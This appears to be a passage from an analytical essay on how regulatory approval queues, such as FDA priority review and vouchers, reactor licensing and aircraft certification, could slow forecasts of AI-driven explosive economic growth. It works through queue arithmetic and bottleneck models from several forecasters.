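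Similarly, the US drug regulator, the FDA, can approve some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, and require a later trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. It has withdrawn some of these drugs after the later trials failed to show a benefit. Because of the faster approval, patients had already taken them by then.

Human biology makes drug trials harder to shorten than most engineering tests. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimate in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* that future AI could make physical research tasks up to 25 times faster and cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster, but that biological limits could severely reduce these gains. The eight senior researchers they consulted were sceptical that experiments would speed up so much. At the maximum speeds, a project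 with one year of thinking and four years of laboratory and clinical work would take about nine weeks. If two of those four years were spent waiting for patient outcomes, and that wait could not be shortened, the project would take just over two years.

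## What does priority review do when capacity is scarce?

Priority review changes which applications a regulator decides first, but not how many it decides. Unless the scheme also brings in extra staff, other applicants wait longer. But if a few designs account for most of the value, a regulator that reviews those first can keep much of the benefit of new products while reviewing only a small share of them.

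### Who waits longer when some go first

Suppose a regulator can decide 100 applications a year and companies file 150. If it gives 20 of those priority review, it can decide only 80 of the other 130. The backlog grows by 50 cases a year with or without priority review, so after four years it contains 200 cases. In a single queue, a new applicant would then wait two years. With priority review, the 20 priority applicants hardly wait, and everyone else waits two and a half years.

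If 130 of the 150 applications filed each year qualify for priority, they alone exceed the regulator's capacity. After four years, even a priority applicant waits 1.2 years, and the regulator never reviews the other 20 applications filed each year. If all 150 qualify, everyone waits two years again.

Priority review also leaves the average time unchanged at a regulator that keeps up with filings but always has some cases waiting, as long as all reviews take the same number of hours. Suppose a share f of applications has priority, and these finish four months sooner than ordinary ones. Compared with a single queue, priority applicants gain 4 × (1 − f) months and the others lose 4 × f months, so the gain from priority shrinks toward zero as more applications receive it.

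| Share with priority | Gain for priority applicants | Loss for the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 months | 0.2 months |
| 55% | 1.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 68% | 1.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 95% | 0.2 months | 3.8 months |

The FDA aims to complete a priority review in six months and a standard review in ten. On average, 55 percent of new drugs have had priority review, and 68 percent did in 2021, according to *Special FDA designations for drug development*. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* uses a broader count that includes every special designation and faster route. About 50 percent of new drugs had at least one of these between 1992 and 2012, and 74 percent did in the following decade.

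The table shows only the effect of reordering. User fees also paid for more reviewers over those years, so the FDA's priority applicants may have gained more than 1.3 months, and the others may have lost less than 2.7 months.

### Reviewing the most valuable designs first

Suppose that 10 of the 150 applications are worth $50 million each, 40 are worth $5 million and 100 are worth $1 million. All take the same number of hours, and the regulator approves everything it reviews. If filings then grow with the same mix, the regulator's 100 places produce these results:

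| Applications a year | Value approved in order of arrival | Value approved, best first | Share of all value, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $533 million | $750 million | 94% |
| 1,000 | $533 million | $3.5 billion | 66% |
| 3,000 | $533 million | $5 billion | 31% |

Ranking applications multiplies the approved value by up to nine. But once there are 1,500 applications a year, the best group fills all 100 places, so more applications add nothing unless the best designs become more valuable.

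When reviews take different amounts of work, the regulator should rank applications by value per review hour. If a reactor design worth $50 million takes as much work to review as ten ordinary applications worth $60 million in total, the regulator should review the ten applications first.

The ranking doesn't have to be very accurate. With 1,000 applications, 67 are in the top group. If officials could identify only 50 of those and filled the other places at random, they would still approve applications worth about $2.6 billion, five times as much as if they approved them in order of arrival.

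Sorting applications also takes time. If sorting one takes 2 percent of the hours of a full review, sorting 1,000 uses up 20 of the 100 review places, and sorting 5,000 uses up all of them. AI seems better suited to sorting applications than to approving products, because a mistake in the ranking delays a good product but doesn't put a dangerous one on the market.

A regulator concerned with economic growth would also have to consider more than a product's sales. Delaying even a small share of the equipment in a growth loop can slow the whole loop a lot if that equipment has no substitute, so reviewing it first would do much more for growth than first reviewing a consumer product with the same revenue.

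### Can officials tell which products are valuable?

The FDA seems to be reasonably good at choosing which drugs to prioritize. It gives priority to drugs that treat a serious condition and would be a significant improvement on existing treatments, and it decides whether a drug qualifies within 60 days of receiving the application. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites a study that measured health gains in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of life in full health. The median gain per patient was 0.175 for drugs with priority review, 25 times the 0.007 for other drugs. These figures don't account for how many patients each drug helps.

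The FDA has the results of the main clinical trials by the time a company applies. Aviation and nuclear regulators have test data and calculations, but these don't show how many airlines or power companies will buy the design. Customer deposits might be a better guide to a design's value than an official's forecast.

### Earlier advice and extra money

| Scheme | What the applicant gets | What it adds besides a better place in the queue |
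|---|---|---|
| Priority review | A six-month goal instead of ten | Nothing |
| Breakthrough designation | More guidance from the FDA during development | Earlier advice |
| Tradable voucher | A six-month goal for a drug that would not otherwise qualify | An extra fee |
| National priority voucher | A target of one to two months | More contact before filing, but no extra fee |
| Fast-track patent examination | A final decision in about a year | An extra fee |

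Breakthrough designation, which began in 2012, mainly saves time before the company files. Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, found that it shortened clinical development by 23 percent without affecting the drugs' later safety record. If development takes seven years, that is about 19 months, far more than priority review can save. Trial designs became simpler, and inexperienced companies benefited most. The review itself hardly gets faster. Xconomy's *Drug Review Times Not Shortened Much by Single Expedited Review Designation* reports GAO's finding that drugs in two or three expedited schemes finished review only 17 days sooner than drugs in none. Advising companies also takes FDA staff time, so the agency could not do it for every company without hiring.

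A company earns a priority review voucher when the FDA approves its drug for a tropical disease, a rare childhood disease or a threat such as anthrax. It can use the voucher for any later drug or sell it. According to GAO's *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020), the FDA awarded 31 vouchers up to September 2019. Companies had used 16 of them on drugs for conditions such as diabetes and arthritis, and had bought 12 of those 16 from someone else.

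FDA officials complained that companies could "purchase" a priority review at the expense of other public health work, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Pediatric Voucher Program, Findings Inconclusive* (2016). The total displacement must have been small, because vouchers accounted for less than 1 percent of the agency's reviews in any year from 2011 to 2018. A single division could still have trouble, because the FDA gets only 90 days' notice that a company will use a voucher. That is too little time to hire a specialist, even with the extra fee of about $2.5 million (in 2019). The agency doesn't track whether the fee covers the cost.

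The US patent office sells faster examination under a scheme called Track One. In 2025 the extra fee was about $4,500, with large discounts for small companies, and the office accepted at most 20,000 requests a year, about 4 percent of filings. If those applicants get their first reply 18 months before everyone else, reordering the queue makes the others wait about three weeks longer. If half of all applicants bought priority and the gap stayed the same, the others would wait nine months longer. The cap therefore keeps waits short for applicants who pay and limits the added delay for those who don't.

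Reactor and aircraft regulators have also ranked projects. During the surge in reactor applications from 2007 to 2009, the NRC chose one reference application for each design and reused the conclusions of that review for later plants of the same design. Vogtle became the reference plant for its reactor type, which may help explain why it got its licence almost five years before Lee. Choosing a reference application can change the order of reviews and also increase the number completed, because later reviews take fewer hours. The FAA used to make some companies wait before starting a certification project. Since 2014 it has let projects start right away and used priorities to decide how quickly its engineers respond, so the waiting happens during projects, where it is harder to see.

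### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much faster scheme, the Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers. Companies cannot sell these vouchers. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five grounds for an award: public health crises, breakthrough therapies, unmet medical needs, domestic manufacturing and affordability. The usual team reviews the drug, then discusses its recommendation with a council of senior officials.

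According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers by November 2026 and approved 12 of the drugs that received them. Several approvals came at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. They included the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss and the first cholesterol pill of its kind.

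The measured review time depends on when the count starts. The FDA reported that it approved two cancer drugs 44 and 55 days after filing. CSPI (2026), a consumer group that opposes the scheme, counted from the announcement of each voucher and got an average of 102 days for the first seven approvals. One of those drugs received its voucher three days before approval; excluding that drug, the average is 119 days. Companies had to submit manufacturing data and proposed labels at least 60 days before filing, according to BioPharm International's *Risks, Resource Strain, and Trade-Offs in FDA's CNPV Pilot Program* (2025). The FDA could therefore do part of the review before its count began.

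The choice of drugs also explains some of the speed. The Associated Press reported in January 2026 that FDA staff picked some of the early drugs because they could review them quickly. CSPI found that at least nine of the 22 drugs were already in another special or faster programme.

The clearest sign that priority review displaces other work comes from the FDA's dermatology division. It had to work exclusively on one voucher drug, bitopertin, and still asked for more time, according to press reports that CSPI cites. A faster review doesn't have to take more total hours, but a small division may not have enough people to fit those hours into two months. The scheme also began while the drug centre was losing about a fifth of its staff. The FDA does not appear to have published how long other applications waited as a result, so the overall effect is unknown.

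The FDA may have saved some of the time by doing less work. For Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill, it agreed to cut its usual 60-day completeness check to two weeks. The Associated Press also reported that after reviewers raised gaps in the application, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The FDA says voucher drugs have to meet the same standards as any other. It delayed two of them, partly over safety concerns, so the target didn't always lead to a quick decision. Richard Pazdur, a former head of the drug centre, said the scheme should aim for efficiency rather than speed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026).

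In November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the scheme, but the health department says it is continuing. However, the FDA has awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May. McGovern reports that career scientists again oversee the timelines for the nine drugs still in the scheme.

### Safety after a faster review

Drugs with priority review were twice as likely as others to have their labels revised after approval, according to a study cited in *Special FDA designations for drug development*. CSPI cites another study, which found that among drugs approved between 1997 and 2014, those that had used a faster route had 38 percent more safety-related label changes.

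These comparisons don't show that speed caused the problems. Priority drugs treat more serious diseases and often work in new ways, so they might have had more unexpected problems after a slow review too. The better result for breakthrough drugs suggests that earlier advice carries less risk than a shorter review, but it doesn't show whether a one-month review is safe. The national vouchers won't show that soon either, because 12 approvals are too few to reveal even a doubling of serious safety problems.

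### Merit, auction, lottery or politics?

Ranking by expected public benefit preserves the most value if officials can predict that benefit and companies can't easily exaggerate it. Published criteria would let outsiders check the choices against what the products later achieved.

An auction would draw on what companies know about their own products, but it would favour profit over public benefit. Three of the companies GAO interviewed said they might use a voucher to beat a competitor to market. Being first with one of two nearly identical drugs can be worth a lot to the company while benefiting patients very little.

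The FDA could pay for more reviewers by selling priority review itself. Tradable priority review vouchers sell for over $100 million, according to the law firm WSGR, and nearly all of that goes to the company that sells the voucher. If the FDA received $100 million for one priority review and a reviewer cost $300,000 a year, the money would pay for about 330 reviewer-years, or roughly 170 reviews at two reviewer-years each. Once the agency had hired and trained the reviewers, giving one applicant priority could shorten the wait for everyone else. The price would fall if the FDA sold many priority reviews, and replacing vouchers with sales would remove a reward for developing drugs for neglected diseases. The few studies GAO found showed that this reward had little or no effect on drug development, although all seven companies it interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions.

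A lottery would be cheap to run and hard to influence by lobbying. It would also provide good evidence about safety, because the winners and losers would otherwise be alike. But the applications it approved would be worth no more in total than those approved in order of arrival, and it would reward companies for filing more applications, which AI makes easier.

Political selection can serve goals that a ranking by health benefit would miss. The first drug approved under the national vouchers was an old antibiotic, chosen to support domestic manufacturing, which elected officials may have good reason to value. But companies may also get priority in return for something else. Ten of the 22 voucher drugs came from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, and CSPI could find no stated reason for 13 of the awards. A published score could include secure supply without allowing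 such bargains.

Small companies do better under some of these methods than others. A small firm that earns a tradable voucher can sell it to pay for its next drug. National vouchers suit small firms less well because they cannot sell them and must have their manufacturing and paperwork ready almost at once. In an auction, a small firm with an excellent product might lose to a richer competitor.

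When the regulator ranks applications by value, some may also never get a review, and officials will sometimes misjudge the value of those applications. The regulator could fill some places in order of arrival instead. In the example with 1,000 applications, filling 20 of the 100 places this way would reduce the approved value by less than 2 percent.

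## How do forecasts of explosive growth and their critics treat regulation?

Forecasts of explosive growth mostly treat regulation as something that might ban AI or delay it once. They seldom include a regulator that takes three years to review each power plant, or one that can decide only a limited number of cases a year. Critics mention approvals but give no numbers, so neither side has worked out how much approvals would slow growth. Forecasters are unworried mainly because they think the gains would be too large to resist and some country would always go ahead. These are good reasons to doubt that regulation could stop growth permanently, but much weaker reasons to expect approvals to speed up within a few doublings of the economy.

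### Restrictions on AI itself

Erdil and Besiroglu devote a section to regulation, meaning limits on training and using AI. Governments could restrict very large training runs, bar AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a person supervises it, or use intellectual property law to keep data from developers. Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that such rules would block explosive growth, which on their scale means a 10 to 33 percent chance. They trace the objection partly to the economist Ben Jones, who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report. In that report, Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, provided that sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

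Forecasters of explosive growth expect limits on AI to get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how far regulation could slow AI's economic effects, and Besiroglu estimates that the cost of training a given model falls by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and a government that wanted to stop it would have to watch hobbyists as well as large companies.

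Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, more than the regulation of nuclear power. But the rules for nuclear power would still apply to a power reactor designed by AI. Cheaper AI training wouldn't help a company run that reactor without a licence, and an inspector could find it about as easily in ten years as now. The 10 to 33 percent estimate therefore concerns a different kind of regulation from pre-market approval.

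Their model has a delay inside the growth loop, the gradual investment lag, but they don't connect it with regulators. They list the effect of regulatory delays among their open questions.

### Growth models with no regulator in them

Forethought's forecast that robots would double about once a year compares what factories and robots produce with what they cost, and does not account for the need for permission to operate. Its appendix is less definite, and concludes that early doubling times would be "on the order of a few years". Forethought mentions regulation briefly, as one influence on how fast companies would start using AI to direct human workers, an earlier stage that could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would be about twice as productive, companies would be three times better run, and twice as many people would do manual work. Little of this requires new products, so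 approvals might hardly slow it, though labour and privacy law could.

Forethought cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have each doubled in number about every two years, as evidence that physical goods can multiply quickly. Companies can sell all of these without a review of each unit. Large solar plants in the United States do wait years for a grid connection, but solar power still grew quickly, which is possible despite the wait when companies file for many projects at once.

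Binder discusses regulation separately from his growth calculations. In the most detailed calculation, he assumes that advanced AI eliminates regulatory time and that construction takes as long as the fastest projects on record. He also leaves out the multi-year order backlogs for aircraft, turbines and transformers, because they measure time spent waiting in line rather than time to build. Ignoring queues at factories is reasonable, since a growing economy will build more factories. Ignoring queues at regulators wouldn't be, because the loop that makes robots and steel can't appoint officials.

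Forethought's notes for an interview with Binder go further and describe roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation", but don't define heavy regulation. If it meant an approval delay on all equipment, the delayed-growth equation could be used to calculate how long the delay could be. Binder's basic estimate is a growth rate of about 0.7 a year, rising to between 1 and 2 a year when companies redesign production for cheap robot labour.

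| Growth rate without approvals | Longest delay that still allows annual doubling | Doubling time with a 3-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 days | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 18 months | 1.5 years |

The claim could hold for reviews of a few months, or for rules that affect only a small and replaceable part of the loop, but it doesn't hold for a three-year wait on everything, even at the top of Binder's range. Grilo (2026) makes a related criticism in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, arguing that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

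### What the critics add

Matt Clancy, an economist who was at Open Philanthropy at the time of the debate, is much more specific about approvals. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI, and many of them are regulators. New drugs need trials and FDA approval, autonomous aircraft need FAA clearance, buildings need planning permission and environmental assessments, and many professions need licences. He thinks governments will eventually update these rules for a world with advanced AI, but slowly, because changes must go through democratic politics.

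Clancy puts the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent if AI can do most or all human tasks, and Besiroglu puts it at 65 percent. In their debate, they define explosive growth as growth at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for at least a decade. At 20 percent a year, income per person would multiply by 6.2 in a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu require only that world output exceed its previous peak by 30 percent in some year, so a short burst of growth could meet their definition but not the one used in the debate.

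Only some of Clancy's examples affect the growth loop. A robot economy needs factories and power plants, so planning permission and environmental assessments could slow every round of reinvestment. But it can build more robots without new medicines or licensed cosmetologists. Binder similarly argues that the work of doctors and lawyers has no bearing on how fast the machine economy can grow.

Clancy and Binder also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it to GDP. Clancy expects the sectors that AI transforms to become cheap and shrink as a share of GDP. They could both be right. The number of robots could double every year while measured GDP grows far more slowly, because people spend most of their money on things that AI can't speed up.

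Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, believes that AI is a normal technology, "kind of like electricity or the internet", as Bankless puts it in introducing a debate with him. Clancy similarly notes that US growth stayed close to 2 percent a year per person even as electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed the material world. On this view, approvals are one of many ordinary reasons why a new technology takes decades to spread.

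A participant in Epoch AI's podcast on AI in 2040 says that AI has so far spread extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks "don't seem to exist in practice". AI's rapid spread counts against the idea that all technologies spread slowly, but it is weak evidence of how fast a regulator would license reactors. People have mostly adopted AI as software, which they can usually start using without anyone's approval.

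| Work | How regulation appears | Is it in the growth loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Limits on training and using AI | No, although the model has a general investment lag |
| Forethought | A passing mention | No |
| Binder | Slower deployment, or a ban that some countries reject | No, and the fast case sets regulatory time to zero |
| Clancy's side of Clancy and Besiroglu | Many separate approvals and licences | Some of them would be, but he has no numbers |

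### Would large gains break down approval rules?

Besiroglu's main reply to Clancy is that AI would be too valuable to hold back. The argument needs four premises:

1. AI that can do most human work would raise output by orders of magnitude.
2. The larger the gain from a technology, the more people will pay or campaign to remove rules that block it.
3. That pressure would change approval rules, or let companies get around them.
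4. The change would come soon enough to matter in an economy that could double every year or two.

Clancy replies that the argument assumes its conclusion, because there won't be much pressure to change the rules if data, testing or other obstacles keep AI's gains moderate. Approvals could be one of those obstacles. Voters can't see the income they would have had with faster approvals, and companies don't have the extra profits to spend on pushing for change.

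The second premise is at least partly testable, and Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulatory delays follow a power law in the value of a technology. Drug reviews offer a very rough estimate. The median drug with priority review brought 25 times the health gain per patient of other drugs, and the FDA's goal for it was six months instead of ten. If delay varies with value to the power −k, these figures give

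k = ln(10/6) / ln(25) ≈ 0.16

A product worth a hundred times as much would then wait about half as long, so a three-year delay would fall to about a year and a half. Even this probably overstates the speedup, because priority applicants gain time partly by delaying others in the queue, and not every product can go first. On the other hand, health gain per patient isn't the same as economic value, and nobody has observed how a legislature responds to a technology that could multiply national income by ten.

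Boeing's experience suggests that regulators can resist a lot of commercial pressure. After the door-panel accident, the FAA limited 737 MAX production for well over a year despite thousands of orders. The plane's value didn't weaken the FAA's position, because the public had just seen what could go wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves think that visible failures of AI systems would make strict regulation more likely.

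Agencies change faster in other circumstances. The FAA took less than two years to replace exemptions for small drones with a general rule, and the NRC changed its reactor schedules on the day of the president's order. But the FDA's generic-drug programme took eight years from its first request for fees to a clear rise in decisions. An economy that could double every year could double eight times in that period. The fourth premise therefore looks the weakest, particularly where an agency needs money from its legislature.

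Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. He is writing about new rules for AI, but if Congress can't pass those in time, it probably can't loosen old rules, such as those for aircraft certification, or expand the FDA in time either.

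Large gains could also weaken regulation without persuading voters. Besiroglu suggests that AI might let governments automate the suppression of protest, and that the people who profit from growth could then shape the rules. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) model this possibility formally in *Automation and Repression*. In the model, automation raises capital owners' share of income and makes a workers' revolt more likely. A state that represents the owners can reduce that risk by limiting automation, redistributing income through taxes, or repressing political action. Redistribution and repression leave room for more automation. As capital accumulates, the state tends towards repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak.

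In that model, rising wealth erodes a limit on automation. But the limit exists to protect the owners from a revolt, and they would have other reasons to want safe aircraft and reactors, so even a government that ignored its workers completely might keep the FAA. The model gives much stronger support to the prediction that limits on automation would weaken than to the prediction that safety approval in general would collapse.

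Erdil and Besiroglu's closest historical example is Britain's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from leaving the country, but people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints between the 1780s and 1840s, and Britain eventually repealed the laws. The case shows how hard it is to contain knowledge, but approval rules restrict the use of a technology, not knowledge of it. A company may publish the full blueprints of a reactor and still need permission to switch it on.

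### Would rival countries go ahead anyway?

Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but thinks that stopping it would be very hard. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An automated economy could be built almost anywhere.
2. A country that allowed one would be vastly richer, and militarily stronger, within a few years.
3. Countries that want to hold back can't reliably stop all the others.
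4. So at least one country will go ahead, and the rest must follow or fall behind.

The arithmetic of exponential growth supports his argument. If a country with 1 percent of world output abolished approvals and grew at 0.7 a year, while a three-year delay held everyone else to 0.29, it would match the rest of the world's combined output after about 11 years. A country that started with 10 percent would need little more than five years. After that, most world growth would come from the country without the delay, and the other countries' rules would have postponed explosive growth rather than prevented it.

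This assumes that the country can make everything it needs. If it has to import advanced chips or machine tools from countries with slow approvals, their delays slow its growth too. Binder argues that many countries have the raw materials for an enormous industrial base, but that doesn't mean they already have the factories. In his work on the transition, he also finds that the economy must first produce far more machinery and metal than it does now.

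He also gives the example of a US state that bans robots and loses the build-out to its neighbours. Planning rules could well have this effect, because they vary from place to place. But federal agencies run aircraft certification, reactor licensing and drug approval, so a company can't avoid them by moving to another state. Moving abroad might help a robot factory that supplies itself, but an aircraft maker would still need other countries to accept its aircraft before selling them there.

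So far, safety regulators have cooperated more than they have undercut one another. The US and Canadian regulators, for example, worked together on the BWRX-300 reactor. When Canada licensed construction 17 months before the NRC did, the United States made no obvious move to drop its own review, though neither country stood to gain a decisive military advantage from a single 300-megawatt reactor.

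Military competition would probably change this. Forethought expects rival states to compete to develop new military technologies, and its *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage in industrial growth. An authoritarian government could presumably overrule objections to a new power plant faster than a democracy could, but it would find it just as hard to tell whether an untested design is safe, and a reactor failure would reduce the capacity available for growth under any political system.

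A democracy under military pressure could exempt arms factories and the power plants that supply them from its approval system, and keep the usual reviews for everyone else. The growth loop might then run almost without delay inside the exempt sector. Competition seems more likely to lead to such exemptions than to a general race to deregulate. With these exemptions, a country could have a fast-growing economy and still have a slow FDA.

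### Can one slow sector hold back the rest?

The best argument for taking regulation seriously is that an economy needs many things at once. If nine tasks out of ten become almost free, the tenth can still limit production. Erdil and Besiroglu work out how much. They assume that output depends on a large number of tasks, and that AI supplies unlimited input to all of them except a fraction f. Total output then rises by a factor of

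gain = f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another. It is negative when the tasks complement one another, and a more negative value means a worse bottleneck. With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, the exponent is −2, and output rises a hundredfold.

At ρ = −1, output behaves like a car's average speed over a road with ten equal stretches. If the car covers nine of them instantly, the journey takes a tenth of the time, so the average speed is ten times as high. Output rises by another factor of ten because everyone who used to do the nine automated tasks moves to the last one, which then has ten times as many workers.

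Erdil and Besiroglu base their range for ρ, about −1.2 to −0.14, on studies of how easily US companies replace workers with capital. Economists usually express this ease of replacement as the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = −1, σ is 0.5, so if labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital, companies use about 0.5 percent less labour relative to capital.

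Regulatory approval could differ from this in both parts of the calculation. A company can't replace a missing licence with more steel or robots, so no substitution is possible for any one product. The economy as a whole may still be able to substitute, for example by building solar panels while reactors wait for approval. The right value of ρ therefore depends on whether something that needs no approval can do the same job, which we can't determine from data on workers and machines.

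The freed workers are a bigger problem. They can't move into the last task if it consists of waiting for a fatigue test, or if the agency has no budget to hire them. Without them, the gain is only f^(1/ρ):

| ρ | 10% not automated, workers move | 10%, workers can't move | 25% not automated, workers move | 25%, workers can't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 times | 10 times | 16 times | 4 times |
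| −2 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 8 times | 2 times |
| −5 | 16 times | 1.6 times | 5.3 times | 1.3 times |
| No substitution | 10 times | No gain | 4 times | No gain |

To average more than 30 percent growth a year, a hundredfold gain has to arrive within about 18 years, a tenfold gain within nine, and a 3.2-fold gain within little more than four. However fast it arrived, a 3.2-fold gain could not meet the definition used in the debate, which requires income per person to grow at least 6.2-fold.

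Both sides of the argument assume that displaced workers can move to the tasks machines haven't taken over. Clancy describes a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones in which an invention requires completing every task on a long list. If machines take over half of the tasks and the displaced workers retrain, the remaining tasks have twice the staff, and progress takes half the time. Binder says that if people must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Both results correspond to the formula's bottom row, where the gain is 1/f, and neither gain occurs if workers can't move to the remaining tasks.

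An economy that had automated most work would have plenty of potential reviewers. The FDA's drug centre employs about 5,000 people, so recruiting 20 times as many would take a tiny share of the workforce. But hiring them would require money, training and supervision, and the centre has grown slowly even in good years. Binder expects AI to take over the last tasks by the time the economy has grown 20-fold, which would take just over four years at a growth rate of 0.7 a year. By comparison, the FDA needed about three years to turn its new generic-drug fees into extra decisions, and certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years.

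If approvals stay essential and can't be replaced, the formula implies that once everything else is abundant, output is a fixed multiple of what the approval-bound sector supplies, so the two grow at the same rate. That sector also becomes a large part of the economy. Suppose AI increases the input to nine tasks in ten by a factor of 100 and the last task doesn't change. At ρ = −1, output rises about ninefold, and the last task's share of spending rises from 10 percent to 92 percent. This is Clancy's point that sectors shrink as a share of GDP when they become cheap. As Besiroglu argues, the reward for finding a way around the regulator would also be enormous.

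Besiroglu thinks AI could shorten delays that hiring more workers can't. A company could launch tens or hundreds of different rocket designs at about the same time, instead of launching one, studying the explosion and trying again a year later. AI could also design more informative experiments and replace others with simulations. Running tests in parallel would shorten the fixed delay (τ), but a regulator that had to oversee each test would have far more work, so its review capacity (μ) could become the constraint.

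### Do many small obstacles add up?

Clancy expects regulation to hold back growth together with shortages of materials, data and time, each in different sectors. He doesn't claim that regulation alone would prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu's probabilities can be used to check how much it matters that obstacles act together. Of the nine objections they consider, they rate five "unlikely" to block explosive growth (10 to 33 percent each) and four "very unlikely" (1 to 10 percent each).

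If the nine were independent, the probability that none of them blocked it would be:

| Probabilities used | Chance that no objection succeeds |
|---|---|
| Lowest in each range | 57% |
| Middle of each range | 24% |
| Highest in each range | 9% |

Erdil and Besiroglu find most of the objections weak, yet their middle figure is not far above Clancy's 10 to 20 percent. Their overall estimate is higher, between 33 and 66 percent, because they think the objections would tend to succeed or fail together. AI that is extremely good at solving problems would find ways around most bottlenecks, but if AI is less powerful than they expect, several bottlenecks would hold at once.

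Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether obstacles are independent, and regulation is probably more independent than most. Better AI makes it easier to find substitutes for scarce materials and to design robots, and it can write a safety analysis or draft a rule in a day. But it doesn't make a legislature vote sooner, and it may frighten officials into more caution. Approval reform alone would not change these forecasts much. If regulation were the only one of the nine obstacles to disappear, the middle estimate would rise from 24 to 30 percent.

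### What the models would need to add

Binder's calculations would be the easiest to extend because they already give each industry and each kind of equipment its own lag. He could add regulatory time back to the lags for those that need approval. His results for construction lags suggest that a one-year review of every completed factory and power plant could reduce the growth rate by about a fifth.

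Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model would need to separate equipment that can start work immediately from equipment that has to wait for approval. Their bottleneck formula would also need the rate at which approvals can grow and the share of freed workers who could become reviewers. Neither number is easy to forecast, but the FDA's past hiring and decisions are a better starting point than assuming that all of those workers could become reviewers.

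Jones, in *AI and Economic Growth*, explains that living standards depend in the long run on the total number of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for them. AI would add an enormous number of researchers. But in industries where new designs need approval before use, only approved ideas raise output, so models based on ideas need to include an approval step between invention and use.

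Clancy's argument would benefit from the same treatment. For each approval on his list, a forecaster would have to ask whether the loop needs the product, whether a substitute exists, and whether the wait comes from a fixed test or a shortage of reviewers. Drug trials, for example, would still count as a limit on health and measured GDP, but not on the number of robots. Power plant permits would limit both measured GDP and the number of robots, since a robot economy must double its energy supply to double in size, unless it also becomes more efficient.
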